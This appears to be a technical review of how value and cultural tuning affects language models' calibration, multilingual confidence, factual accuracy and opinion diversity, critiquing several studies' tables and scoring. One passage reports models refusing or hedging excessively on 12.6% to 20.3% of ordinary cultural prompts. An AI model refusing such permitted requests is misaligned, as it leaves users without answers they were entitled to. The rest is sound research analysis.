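The base model's stated confidence was near 50% on everything, and the tuned model's was near 90%. Neither changed much with the difficulty of the test. On the easy science questions, 90% was close to the tuned model's actual accuracy, so calibration improved. On the harder academic questions, the base model underestimated its accuracy, and the tuned model overestimated its own by a larger margin. The improvement therefore depends partly on which questions were chosen, and it would reverse on a harder set. Base models are also poor at following instructions, so the confidence they state on request may mean very little.

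The effect of tuning on internal confidence depends heavily on the model. Proskurina and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, compared finished releases, so their results cover all of post-training. On MMLU, ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.3% for Mistral-7B and from 4.4% to 21.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.5% to 5.9% for Llama. Xiao and colleagues also found the official Llama model fairly well calibrated, but they found the Tulu version, which starts from the same base model, badly calibrated. This suggests that the training recipe matters more than the base model, though the comparison is rough because the question sets differ.

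### What to expect when the preferences are about values

None of these experiments used preference pairs about national or cultural values, so their bearing on value tuning is a matter of inference.

The safest inference is that tuning a model toward Swiss or Korean values with RLHF or DPO carries some risk of sharper internal probabilities and worse calibration. Tuning it toward politeness should carry the same risk, because the formula for the optimum does not depend on what the preferences are about. The size of the risk depends on the training recipe and varies widely, as Llama and Tulu show. A before-and-after test that finds an increase in ECE in a value-tuned model therefore doesn't show that the values caused it.

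The choice of values could still matter if it affects how much raters agree. Suppose a panel from one country splits 95 to 5 on a pair of answers where a mixed international panel splits 70 to 30. With an indifferent reference model and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the odds after tuning would be 361 to 1 for the national panel and 5.4 to 1 for the mixed one. If the raters are unanimous, no finite difference in reward fits the data best, and only early stopping or some other limit keeps the difference from growing. A single language model that applies a charter, as with Apertus, may come close to unanimity because it is one judge. But many value questions divide a country deeply, and pairs drawn from those would sharpen the model less. Developers could check this before training by having several raters judge each pair and recording how often they disagree.

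The evidence gives little reason to expect preference tuning to reduce accuracy in general. Losses look more likely on tasks whose format differs sharply from the preferred answers, as in Yuan's experiment, and on facts that the raters themselves get wrong or find unwelcome. Losses on such facts would barely change the average score on a broad knowledge test, because few of its questions cover them.

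The calibration repairs carry over to value-tuned models, but they may also weaken the tuned values. Calibration-aware fine-tuning left models about as good as before at giving the answers people prefer. The repaired models won between 46% and 62% of direct comparisons with the original models on general requests. No one has checked whether tuned values survive it equally well. Blending a model with its base version looks riskier, because it moves every parameter back toward a model without the value tuning and may undo that tuning. A developer who repairs calibration after value tuning would need to retest both the values and the calibration.

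## Confidence in languages the tuning did not cover

When a country adapts another developer's model, that developer has usually tuned it already, often mainly in English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the tuning of Meta's Llama 3 as primarily English-focused. A Nigerian developer who offers such a model in Yoruba inherits any effects of that tuning on its Yoruba answers, even before adding Nigerian values.

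Tuning a model in one language can change its confidence in others because the same parameters process all of them. The studies of this problem vary the language of the questions, not the values in the training data. A difference between languages can't be treated as a difference between values, partly because the political content of a model's answers can change with the language. These studies are still useful for value tuning because they measure how well an adapted model's confidence matches its accuracy in the national language before value tuning begins.

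### How instruction tuning spreads overconfidence

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three open base models on each of three public instruction datasets, which they describe as being in high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text). They then tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has four-option questions in 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, which has questions with up to ten options in 29 languages. Each test has the same questions in every language. They measured the models' internal confidence, using the probabilities assigned to the answer options.

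Average results on GlobalMMLU were as follows. The last column gives the ECE when training included label smoothing, a repair explained below.

| Model | Instruction data | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Alpaca | 32.6% → 37.0% | 0.051 → 0.242 | 0.170 |
| Gemma2-2B | OpenHermes | 32.6% → 37.2% | 0.051 → 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Gemma2-2B | Tulu3 | 32.6% → 35.9% | 0.051 → 0.185 | 0.043 |
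| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 35.4% → 34.8% | 0.041 → 0.192 | 0.159 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 35.4% → 37.2% | 0.041 → 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu3 | 35.4% → 39.1% | 0.041 → 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 43.1% → 44.0% | 0.023 → 0.162 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenHermes | 43.1% → 43.9% | 0.023 → 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu3 | 43.1% → 44.0% | 0.023 → 0.073 | 0.038 |

Average ECE rose in all nine combinations of model and tuning data. Llama's ECE roughly tripled with Tulu3, while its accuracy rose by less than one point. The increase in ECE ranged from 0.012 for Mistral with OpenHermes to 0.266 for Gemma with the same data. The models were instruction-tuned without preference pairs, so preference collapse can't explain the increases.

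Yoruba does not appear in the tuning data, according to Huang and colleagues. After OpenHermes tuning, Gemma answered 29.6% of the Yoruba questions correctly, up from 27.6%. Guessing would get 25%. Gemma's ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.240. If the tuned model was overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence was about 54%. Tuning seems to have raised its confidence much more than its accuracy.

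| Language | Gemma2-2B with OpenHermes: accuracy | ECE | Llama-3.1-8B with Tulu3: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.1% → 52.9% | 0.032 → 0.311 | 60.3% → 60.9% | 0.020 → 0.092 |
| Bengali | 30.1% → 33.2% | 0.069 → 0.373 | 37.5% → 38.3% | 0.027 → 0.061 |
| Yoruba | 27.6% → 29.6% | 0.068 → 0.240 | 30.8% → 32.3% | 0.052 → 0.057 |

However, calibration also got worse in English, and by more than in Yoruba. With Tulu3, Llama's calibration barely changed in Yoruba and improved slightly in Telugu, where ECE fell from 0.042 to 0.039. So the results support the claim that the damage spreads to languages outside the tuning data, but not that those languages always suffer most. Perhaps tuning raises a model's confidence less in Yoruba when the model handles Yoruba very poorly.

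The results on MMLU-ProX are less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Mistral's average ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.132 with OpenHermes and 0.129 with Tulu3, but rose to 0.197 with Alpaca. It is unclear how much weight the two decreases deserve, because the paper's averages don't match its results for individual languages. Before tuning, Mistral's ECE was 0.022 in English, 0.034 in Spanish and 0.110 in Telugu, and at least twenty languages were below the reported average of 0.150. Tuning with OpenHermes raised ECE in most of those languages.

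The same tables show a clearer exception in Llama, which was badly calibrated on these ten-option questions before tuning. Tuning on Tulu3 improved its calibration in most languages. In Hindi, Tulu3 lowered its ECE from 0.256 to 0.055, while Alpaca raised it to 0.380. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't worsen calibration on every test, and the choice of instruction data can matter more than whether the language appears in it.

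### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target is 100% probability for the next fragment of text in the example and zero for every other fragment. A model can always lower its training error by moving closer to 100%, so it learns to be extremely sure. Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target away from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ labels:

$$\text{target}(k)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } k \text{ is the correct label}\\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

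With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and four labels, the correct label gets a target probability of 92.5% and the others get 2.5% each. A language model chooses among many thousands of text fragments, so the correct one gets just over 90%. With these targets, a model that assigns the correct fragment 99.9% has a higher training error than one that assigns it 90%. Huang and colleagues show that smoothing is roughly equivalent to penalizing the distance between the model's top score and its other scores. The penalty acts on parameters that all languages share, which is probably why smoothing on the instruction data alone also helps in languages missing from that data.

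With OpenHermes and Tulu3, smoothing removed most of the increase in ECE. Gemma's average ECE after OpenHermes tuning was 0.044 with smoothing, slightly better than the base model's, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. In Yoruba, smoothing lowered its ECE from 0.240 to 0.065. With Alpaca, smoothing removed at most about two-fifths of the increase. In Amharic, it raised the Alpaca-tuned Mistral's ECE from 0.144 to 0.204 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and to 0.321 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2.

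Smoothing also has to happen during training, so a government that adapts a finished model can smooth its own value tuning but not the developer's. Smoothing doesn't teach the model any Yoruba either. A smoothed model that is right 29% of the time is less overconfident but still nearly useless for answering these questions.

### When the error runs the other way

Outside English, models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Zhou and colleagues tested models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on human-translated questions. On a version of MMLU in 15 languages, Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages, where Zhou and colleagues describe the model as underconfident. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, with an ECE of 20.7% in English and 26.8% in the others.

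Llama was underconfident on average, with 36.0% confidence and 43.2% accuracy, but its average ECE of 22.4% was much larger than that seven-point gap. It must therefore have been overconfident in some languages or confidence bands and underconfident in others. That would also explain why temperature scaling slightly increased its ECE, to 23.4%, since a single adjustment can't correct errors in both directions.

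These comparisons are between different models, so they can't show that English-focused tuning caused the gap. The text used in the first stage of training could also have caused it. ECE was 1.6 points worse outside English for Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, and 5.5 points worse for Qwen2.5, which was trained on 29.

Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that tuning has an effect inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and testers normally read confidence from the last one. In most languages other than English, a layer shortly before the last gave better-calibrated confidence than the last layer did. Combining the better-calibrated layers for each language cut Llama's average ECE from 22.4% to 6.0% without further training. This suggests that the model contains usable information about its own accuracy and that the final layer distorts it.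 English-focused tuning could cause that distortion, but testing this would require taking the same measurements before and after tuning.

### Internal and stated confidence in seven languages

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models across languages. It tests 23 model variants from five families on 1,000 questions per language, in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Terranova and her coauthors measured confidence in four ways: the probabilities of the answer letters, agreement among ten repeated answers, a stated percentage, and a hedging phrase converted into a range of probabilities.

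Instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of both internal measures of confidence, although they became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It improved the calibration of stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues attribute this improvement to the tuned models being better at following instructions and answering in the required form. Proskurina and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared released models.

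Models were significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French. This might only reflect accuracy, since models are usually more accurate in English and higher accuracy tends to reduce ECE when a model is overconfident. To check, Terranova and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted ECE from the language, the model and the way of measuring confidence, then added accuracy. Accuracy explained a further 13% of the variation, but language still had a clear effect (p < 0.000001). The regression assumes a linear relationship between accuracy and ECE, so it may not remove all of accuracy's influence. All seven languages are also high-resource, so the result may not hold for lower-resource languages such as Yoruba or Tamil.

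### One threshold for every language

Applications often act automatically on a model's confidence. A public agency might let a model handle any request it classifies with at least 90% confidence and send the rest to a clerk. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested that rule on three commercial services that return a probability for each option in a fixed list. They used 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and fixed their main analysis in advance.

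OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly classified a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would get an automatic answer. Overall, the model cleared the threshold on 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. Lower accuracy explains only part of this gap. Among requests that a service classified correctly in both English and the other language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average across the three services.

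ECE did not reveal the problem in gpt-6-luna, because no language's ECE differed detectably from that of English. A model can be equally well calibrated in two languages and still have lower confidence in one of them. Anyone checking a national model therefore needs to report both ECE and the share of requests that clear the threshold in each language.

Even when Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language to allow 5% errors, the services handled a share of English requests 17 to 19 percentage points higher than the average for the other languages. Awkward translation doesn't fully explain the difference, because a gap of 25 to 33 points also appeared on requests that native speakers of 16 African languages wrote and people then translated into English. Translating every request into English first cut the main gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. This remedy is uncomfortable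 for a sovereign model, because requests in the country's own language would have to be translated into English.

A shared threshold can also let more mistakes through. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open models built for similar decisions in 14 languages. Outside English, average accuracy fell by 3.5 points but average confidence fell by only 1.8. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the error rate, even though the models accepted fewer answers in Tamil.

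Accuracy loss depended heavily on the starting model. In Tamil, all eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. In 81 further training runs, Du and colleagues found that tuning repaired calibration more readily than accuracy. These runs trained the models on questions with known answers, much as Xiao and colleagues did in their repair, which helps explain the apparent conflict with Huang's results. A few thousand examples in the target language reduced the large accuracy losses but did not eliminate them.

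A country that tests models with machine-translated questions could miss a gap between their performance in English and in its own language. Du and colleagues gave models the same questions in human translations and in translations by a language model, and accuracy was higher with the language model's translations in all 23 comparisons. On a reading test in Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with human translations, but only 6.2 points lower with the language model's.

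### Hedging words and their readers

People who use a chatbot usually see words, not probabilities, and languages differ in how much doubt their speakers normally express. According to linguistic research summarized by Terranova and colleagues, Japanese speakers often soften claims to avoid sounding too assertive; German, Mandarin and Hindi speakers use more words that strengthen a claim; and English and French speakers tend to use moderate expressions.

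Models reproduce some of these habits. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Llama models the same 7,494 questions in five languages and told them to include an expression of certainty or doubt. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak ones such as "I think". Strong expressions made up 42% of its expressions in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. The prompts had equal numbers of certain and uncertain examples in every language, so the mix of examples doesn't explain the difference. When GPT-4o used a strong expression, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

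More hedging in Japanese may not protect Japanese readers from trusting wrong answers. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people the openings of answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English counterpart. If "I think" is the normal way to make a statement in Japanese, readers have little reason to treat it as a warning.

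Terranova and colleagues instead asked between seven and ten native speakers per language what probability of being correct each of 80 answers conveyed. The speakers gave a lowest and highest probability for each answer. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain phrases as more confident than the other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to the most certain phrases. A language model had written the phrases separately in each language rather than translating them, so the wording may account for some of the difference. Japanese speakers also disagreed among themselves about a sentence meaning "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now". Some took the double hedge as near-zero confidence and others as moderate doubt.

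These conventions make it hard to measure how cultural tuning affects calibration. Tuning a model toward Japanese manners would probably make it hedge more, even if its internal confidence stayed the same. A tester who converted those hedges into probabilities on a scale built for English would then record a change in calibration that Japanese readers might not perceive. To avoid this, the tester needs a scale built from Japanese readers' ratings of Japanese phrases.

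## Fine-tuning on value surveys and social norms

Developers usually tune models toward a culture's values with survey answers or descriptions of social norms. *From Surveys to Narratives* is the most direct test of how this material affects factual accuracy. It tuned models toward ten cultures and then gave them a general knowledge test. Scores fell slightly on average, but it is doubtful that the models lost knowledge, because the scores depended heavily on how the models wrote their answers.

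### From survey answers to training data

The World Values Survey (WVS) asks people around the world the same questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports seven waves since 1981, in more than 90 countries. One item is the statement "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer", with four possible answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". To make a training example, researchers put one label before the question and another before the answer. Training then raises the probability of that answer after that question. CultureLLM, an early and popular system trained this way, uses a culture's average opinion and adds reworded versions of the survey material.

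Other researchers train on the answers of individual people, each with a short description of the person's country, age, sex and education. This choice matters for calibration. Suppose 60% of a country agrees with a statement and 40% disagrees, and let $q$ be the probability the model gives to "agree". If the data contain every individual's answer, the average training error is

$$L(q)=-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

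which is lowest at $q=0.6$, the true share. If the data contain only the majority's answer, the error is $-\ln q$, which keeps falling until $q$ reaches 1. A model trained that way learns that everyone agrees.

Several of these studies use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model untouched and trains a small addition to it. A model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a chosen matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses

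$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where the rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With a rank of 64, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs about 524,000 new numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The thin matrices together form an adapter. A developer can keep one adapter per culture and switch between them, and removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. So a LoRA adapter can't permanently destroy a fact, but it can stop the model from producing that fact while the adapter is in use.

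### Ten cultures and a knowledge test

The ten cultures in *From Surveys to Narratives* are Arab, Bengali, Chinese, American, German, Greek, Korean, Brazilian, Turkish and, as one group, Argentine and Mexican. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each, with three sources of data:

- WVS answers, with reworded versions;
- a Wikipedia article about the culture, between 76 and 434 sentences long;
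- NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories, such as one about a woman who texts a friend before visiting and asks when she should leave.

The sources don't always describe the same people. The survey answers for English come from the United States and those for Portuguese from Brazil, but the Wikipedia articles are about the cultures of England and Portugal.

The researchers tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, plus the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained adapters for six passes through the data, changing only part of the attention layers, which control how a model draws on earlier words. They tested cultural fit on 59 datasets of texts that annotators had labeled, mostly for offensive or hateful content. They tested factual knowledge on MMLU, whose questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology have little to do with national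 values.

The table shows the two Llama models' MMLU scores after training on survey data alone, either in English or in the culture's own language. These are F1 scores (explained below) on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Adapter | Base model, English data | Base model, translated data | Instruction-tuned, English data | Instruction-tuned, translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 35.05 | 35.05 | 45.38 | 45.38 |
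| Arabic | 32.24 | 32.83 | 41.99 | 37.81 |
| Bengali | 48.67 | 51.81 | 45.45 | 42.77 |
| Chinese | 38.21 | 41.08 | 41.35 | 46.28 |
| English | 23.00 | 29.58 | 42.81 | 49.18 |
| German | 33.55 | 39.68 | 40.40 | 41.92 |
| Greek | 30.75 | 31.55 | 46.05 | 36.34 |
| Korean | 27.59 | 27.57 | 41.80 | 44.63 |
| Portuguese | 46.41 | 28.77 | 40.11 | 38.08 |
| Spanish | 35.53 | 35.27 | 43.77 | 38.60 |
| Turkish | 19.74 | 18.02 | 43.93 | 40.46 |
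| Average of the ten | 33.57 | 33.62 | 42.78 | 41.61 |

With English data, the average fell by 1.5 points for the base model and 2.6 points for the instruction-tuned model. The paper reports in its text that the instruction-tuned model improved, but its table shows a decline with both kinds of data. With each kind, eight of the ten adapters scored below the untuned model.

The English row gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. English survey data needs no translation, so both runs should have used the same material, yet their scores differ by more than six points for each model, more than twice the average loss. Averages over ten adapters vary less. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.84 across three runs for the instruction-tuned average, so the 2.6-point decline is probably more than chance. The scores for single cultures can't support claims that Turkish values damage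 knowledge or that Bengali values improve it.

### Lost knowledge or a different way of answering

Even before any cultural training, this test missed much of what the models know. The base model started with an F1 score of 35.05 and the instruction-tuned model with 45.38. Proskurina and colleagues, who read the answer from the model's probabilities, measured MMLU accuracy of 64.1% and 68.4% for the same two models. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but they should not differ this much for a model that spreads its answers evenly.

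The scoring procedure explains some of the later results. The researchers let each model write up to 25 tokens, then used a program to search the text for a letter from A to D after an answer label. If the program found none, it recorded the answer as "A". A model that wrote out the correct option in words instead of giving its letter would therefore usually be marked wrong.

After training on NormAd alone, the share of MMLU replies without a usable answer letter rose from zero to 72.3% for the instruction-tuned Llama and 82.7% for Gemma. The caption of the table with these figures describes the NormAd rows as "purposely inflated" without explaining the phrase, so the exact percentages deserve caution. An earlier version of *From Surveys to Narratives* says that a weaker ability to follow instructions probably caused the low MMLU scores.

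Gemma's score of 8.07 after this training can't be a measure of its knowledge, because a model that knew nothing could guess and be right 25% of the time. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it answers "A") with recall (how many of the questions whose answer is A it gets right). If a model always answers "A" and each letter is correct equally often, its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for that letter is

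$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.25\times 1}{0.25+1}=0.4$$

F1 is zero for the other three letters. Averaging over all four, as is common, gives a score of 10 out of 100, which is close to Gemma's.

### The effect of the data mix

Combining the sources changed the scores far more than survey training did.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 45.38 | not reported | not reported |
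| Survey | 42.78 | 45.31 | 68.32 |
| Wikipedia | 26.33 | 8.23 | 58.32 |
| NormAd | 19.63 | 8.07 | 65.57 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 49.02 | 47.05 | 68.22 |
| Survey and NormAd | 50.43 | 55.19 | 67.51 |
| All three | 52.61 | 64.94 | 67.33 |

All three models are instruction-tuned. For Gemma and Qwen, the appendix gives scores without survey training only on the offensiveness tests (40.43 and 49.13), so the paper doesn't show whether that training raised or lowered their MMLU scores.

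The researchers conclude that survey data interferes with factual knowledge and that richer descriptions of a culture offset this. They suggest that Wikipedia stabilizes a model's factual knowledge by supplying context. But Qwen scored lowest when fine-tuned on Wikipedia alone, and Gemma's score stayed near 8.

The format of the training examples is a more likely explanation for the results. Survey examples end with an answer label and a short answer, as the MMLU test requires, while NormAd examples end with an explanation and Wikipedia examples with a description. Models trained on any mix that included survey data gave no unusable replies. They apparently learned the answer format from that data, which would account for most of Gemma's rise from 8.07 to 55.19 when survey data was added to NormAd.

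Unusable replies can't explain all the differences in score, because survey data alone also produced none, yet Llama and Gemma scored higher with the mixes. With all three sources, Llama scored seven points higher than before fine-tuning. Articles on national culture and advice on etiquette contain hardly any mathematics or biology, so the model can't have learned the answers from them. It probably became better at taking the test, for example by favoring one answer letter less. If so, changes in test-taking could also lower a score by 2.6 points.

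The paper's appendix also reports scores based on the probabilities of the answers. With English survey data, the base model's ten adapters scored between 22.53 and 32.53 by this method, a range of 10 points instead of 29. The Bengali adapter went from the highest score to the lowest. If the adapters had changed how much the model knew, their rankings under the two methods should have been more similar.

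However, these near-chance scores are also far below the 64.1% that Proskurina and colleagues got from the same base model's probabilities. Either survey training did much more damage than the written answers suggest, or this scoring method has problems. Scoring the untuned model the same way would show which explanation is right, but the appendix only repeats the rounded baseline from the written test. The appendix doesn't help with the instruction-tuned model either, because nine of that model's ten scores with English data match the written-answer scores to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.

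### Whether the values were responsible

The study has no value-neutral control, so even a real loss of accuracy would not show that the values caused it. The Wikipedia articles come closest to such a control, since they mostly describe history and customs. In all three models, training on the articles alone gave lower MMLU scores than training on survey answers, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the opinions caused the harm. But the articles are a poor control because they differ from the survey data in length and format as well as content.

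The adapters also showed little sign of having learned the values of particular cultures, which makes those values a less likely cause of any loss. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the adapter trained on Argentine and Mexican survey answers did best on eight of the ten cultures' tests. If the adapters had learned their own cultures' values, each should do best on its own culture's texts, such as the Korean adapter on Korean texts. Survey training also slightly lowered the average offensiveness score in all three instruction-tuned models.

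The researchers reported only F1, so the study doesn't show whether calibration changed. Their second scoring method used the models' probabilities, which are most of what is needed to calculate ECE. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning usually raises ECE. Survey training also uses one target answer for each question, so it is likely to worsen calibration too, but this is an inference from other training data.

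### General knowledge in other cultural tuning studies

In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (August 2026) tested general knowledge under better conditions and found almost no loss. They tuned models to give a higher probability to local foods, names and places when a sentence calls for them. After a phrase about a typical Korean dessert drink, for example, the model should give a higher probability to "sikhye" than to "espresso". After a phrase about drinking alone at home, it should favor neither.

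They trained 50 LoRA adapters, five for each of ten languages, with each of the five trained on a different portion of the data. Averaged over five of the languages, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B ranked the Western item above the local one in 33.1% of local-context comparisons before this tuning and 9.0% after. They then ran all 50 adapters through five standard tests and averaged the results.

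| Test | Untuned | After cultural tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 65.34 | 65.22 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 82.24 | 82.04 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.19 | 57.81 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 78.37 | 78.06 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.16 | 44.14 |

Lee and colleagues put five worked examples before each MMLU question to show the base model how to answer. Their untuned model scored 65.34, compared with 35.05 for the same model in *From Surveys to Narratives*. On Lee and colleagues' test, which works on the untuned model, tuning lowered the score by 0.12 points.

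This is good evidence that cultural tuning doesn't have to reduce general knowledge, but weaker evidence about tuning on surveys. Lee and colleagues taught the model which drink suits a sentence, and a preference for sikhye doesn't contradict any fact tested in MMLU. Their method also penalizes the model when its preferences drift in sentences without a cultural cue, and ordinary survey training has no such penalty. A few of the 50 adapters could also have lost general knowledge without changing the average much.

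The tests don't measure calibration, but the TruthfulQA result is weak evidence about it. The version used, MC2, measures the share of probability the model gives to true answers rather than false ones. That share barely changed, so the tuning did not noticeably shift the model's confidence toward common falsehoods.

Liu, Shrestha and Huang (2026), in *ALIGN*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on word associations, the words that native speakers in the United States and China think of when they see another word. On the 50 survey questions where Americans and Chinese people differ most, the tuned Qwen matched the Chinese answer 25 times, up from 13. The paper evaluates word associations and survey values but not general knowledge. Testing the method's effect on general knowledge would be useful because the models' values shifted even though the training data contain no explicit opinions.

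Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *AlignCultura*, measured truthfulness directly, but only on cultural questions. They wrote 1,500 prompts about festivals, crafts, food and similar subjects, and used a language model to judge the answers. Their honesty score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. CultureLLM scored 75.7 and a related system, CulturePark, scored 76.7, compared with 71.6 for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. CultureLLM refused or hedged excessively on 14.1% of prompts and CulturePark on 12.6%, compared with 20.3% for Qwen3-8B.

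These figures fit the idea that cultural tuning makes answers about culture more accurate. But Kashyap and colleagues compared different systems rather than one model before and after tuning, so the difference could come from the underlying models. Their results also don't cover questions outside culture, where a loss of accuracy would be most worrying.

### Calibration to a population's opinions

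Survey training is more likely to distort a model's estimates of what share of a population holds each view than its knowledge of other facts. A model is well calibrated to a population if the probability it gives each answer equals the share of people who would choose it.

The usual way of scoring cultural fit can reward a model for getting this wrong. Suppose again that 60% of people agree with a statement. A model that answers "agree" on behalf of every resident matches 60% of them. A model that answers "agree" at random 60% of the time, reproducing the real split, matches only

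$$0.6\times 0.6+0.4\times 0.4=0.52$$

or 52%. The same is true for any number of options. If $p_k$ is the share of people who choose option $k$, a model that copies the split matches a share $\sum_k p_k^2$ of them, which can never exceed the largest $p_k$. So a score that counts matches goes up when the model exaggerates the majority. Read as a forecast, the constant "agree" amounts to 100% confidence with 60% accuracy, an ECE of 0.40.

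In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) looked for this effect in six instruction-tuned models with four to nine billion parameters. They trained each model on the WVS answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, China, Russia and the United States. They then tested it on the answers of 80 people per country to 31 questions. For each person, they gave the model the person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and asked it to answer as that person.

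Their alignment score measures how close the model's answers are to the real person's, with partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. It rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Their diversity score, which measures how much the model's answers differ for people from different countries (zero means identical answers), fell sharply.

| Model | Diversity, before → after tuning | Share of answers matching the most common human answer | Average number of options used per question |
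|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9% → 47.6% | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8% → 57.7% | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6% → 56.5% | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6% → 55.6% | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5% → 52.3% | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2% → 54.8% | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.61 |

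A second round of training without the American and Australian data gave similar results. In that round Gemma's diversity fell to 0.5, so it gave nearly the same answers whichever country the person came from. The tuning used example answers, not preference pairs, so preference collapse can't have caused the drop.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemma used 1.07 options per question after tuning, which means it almost always gave the same answer to a given question. Only 47.6% of its answers were the most common human answer, so more than half the time it attributed a minority view to everybody. This suggests a worse problem than anchoring to the majority, which is what the paper concludes tuned models do.

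On a question about trust in people of another nationality, for example, 53.8% of real respondents chose "Trust somewhat". Nearly all the tuned models chose "Do not trust very much" every time, an answer that at most 26.9% of people gave. "Trust somewhat" would have earned more exact matches. It would also have earned more partial credit, because an option chosen by more than half of people is the median, and so has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers. This case therefore doesn't fit the explanation suggested by Zhang and colleagues, that the models choose a cautious middle option because it lies close to many people's answers.

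Higher average alignment can also hide losses for particular groups. For one Nigerian profile, alignment fell in every model family, and in one Qwen model it dropped from 51.5 to 37.6.

Part of the flattening may come from the scoring, which counts the answers a model chose and ignores the probability it gave each option. Czolgowski and Iyasele review earlier research which found that traits such as age, sex and education explain less than 10% of the variation in how people judge most subjective material. A model that had learned this correctly would have the same top answer for almost everyone, and if it always gave that answer, it would look flat even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. The models were trained on individual answers, which did push their probabilities toward the real distribution of answers. But the top answer of a well-calibrated model should nearly always be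 the most common human one, and these models gave the most common human answer only about half the time. Comparing the probability of each option with the survey shares would show how much of the problem comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

Zhang and colleagues also examined which neurons (internal units) were most active on the survey questions. In most settings, fewer than 10% of the neurons most active before tuning were still among the most active afterward. They see a risk that tuning erases cultural knowledge, but they present this analysis as an interpretation, not as proof of a cause. A change in activity on opinion questions doesn't show that a model has lost knowledge, and they didn't pair the analysis with factual questions.

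Another study in Czolgowski and Iyasele's review found that models could often describe a group's spread of opinion accurately but failed to reproduce it when answering as members of the group. A model whose answers became less varied after tuning might therefore still give accurate percentages when asked for them, but none of these tuning studies checked this.

Czolgowski and Iyasele chose a measure that doesn't reward exaggeration, the normalized Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn the model's spread of answers into the human one, multiplied by how far it moves along the scale and divided by the scale's length. In the 60–40 example, the distance is 0.4 for the model that always answers "agree" and zero for the one that reproduces the split.

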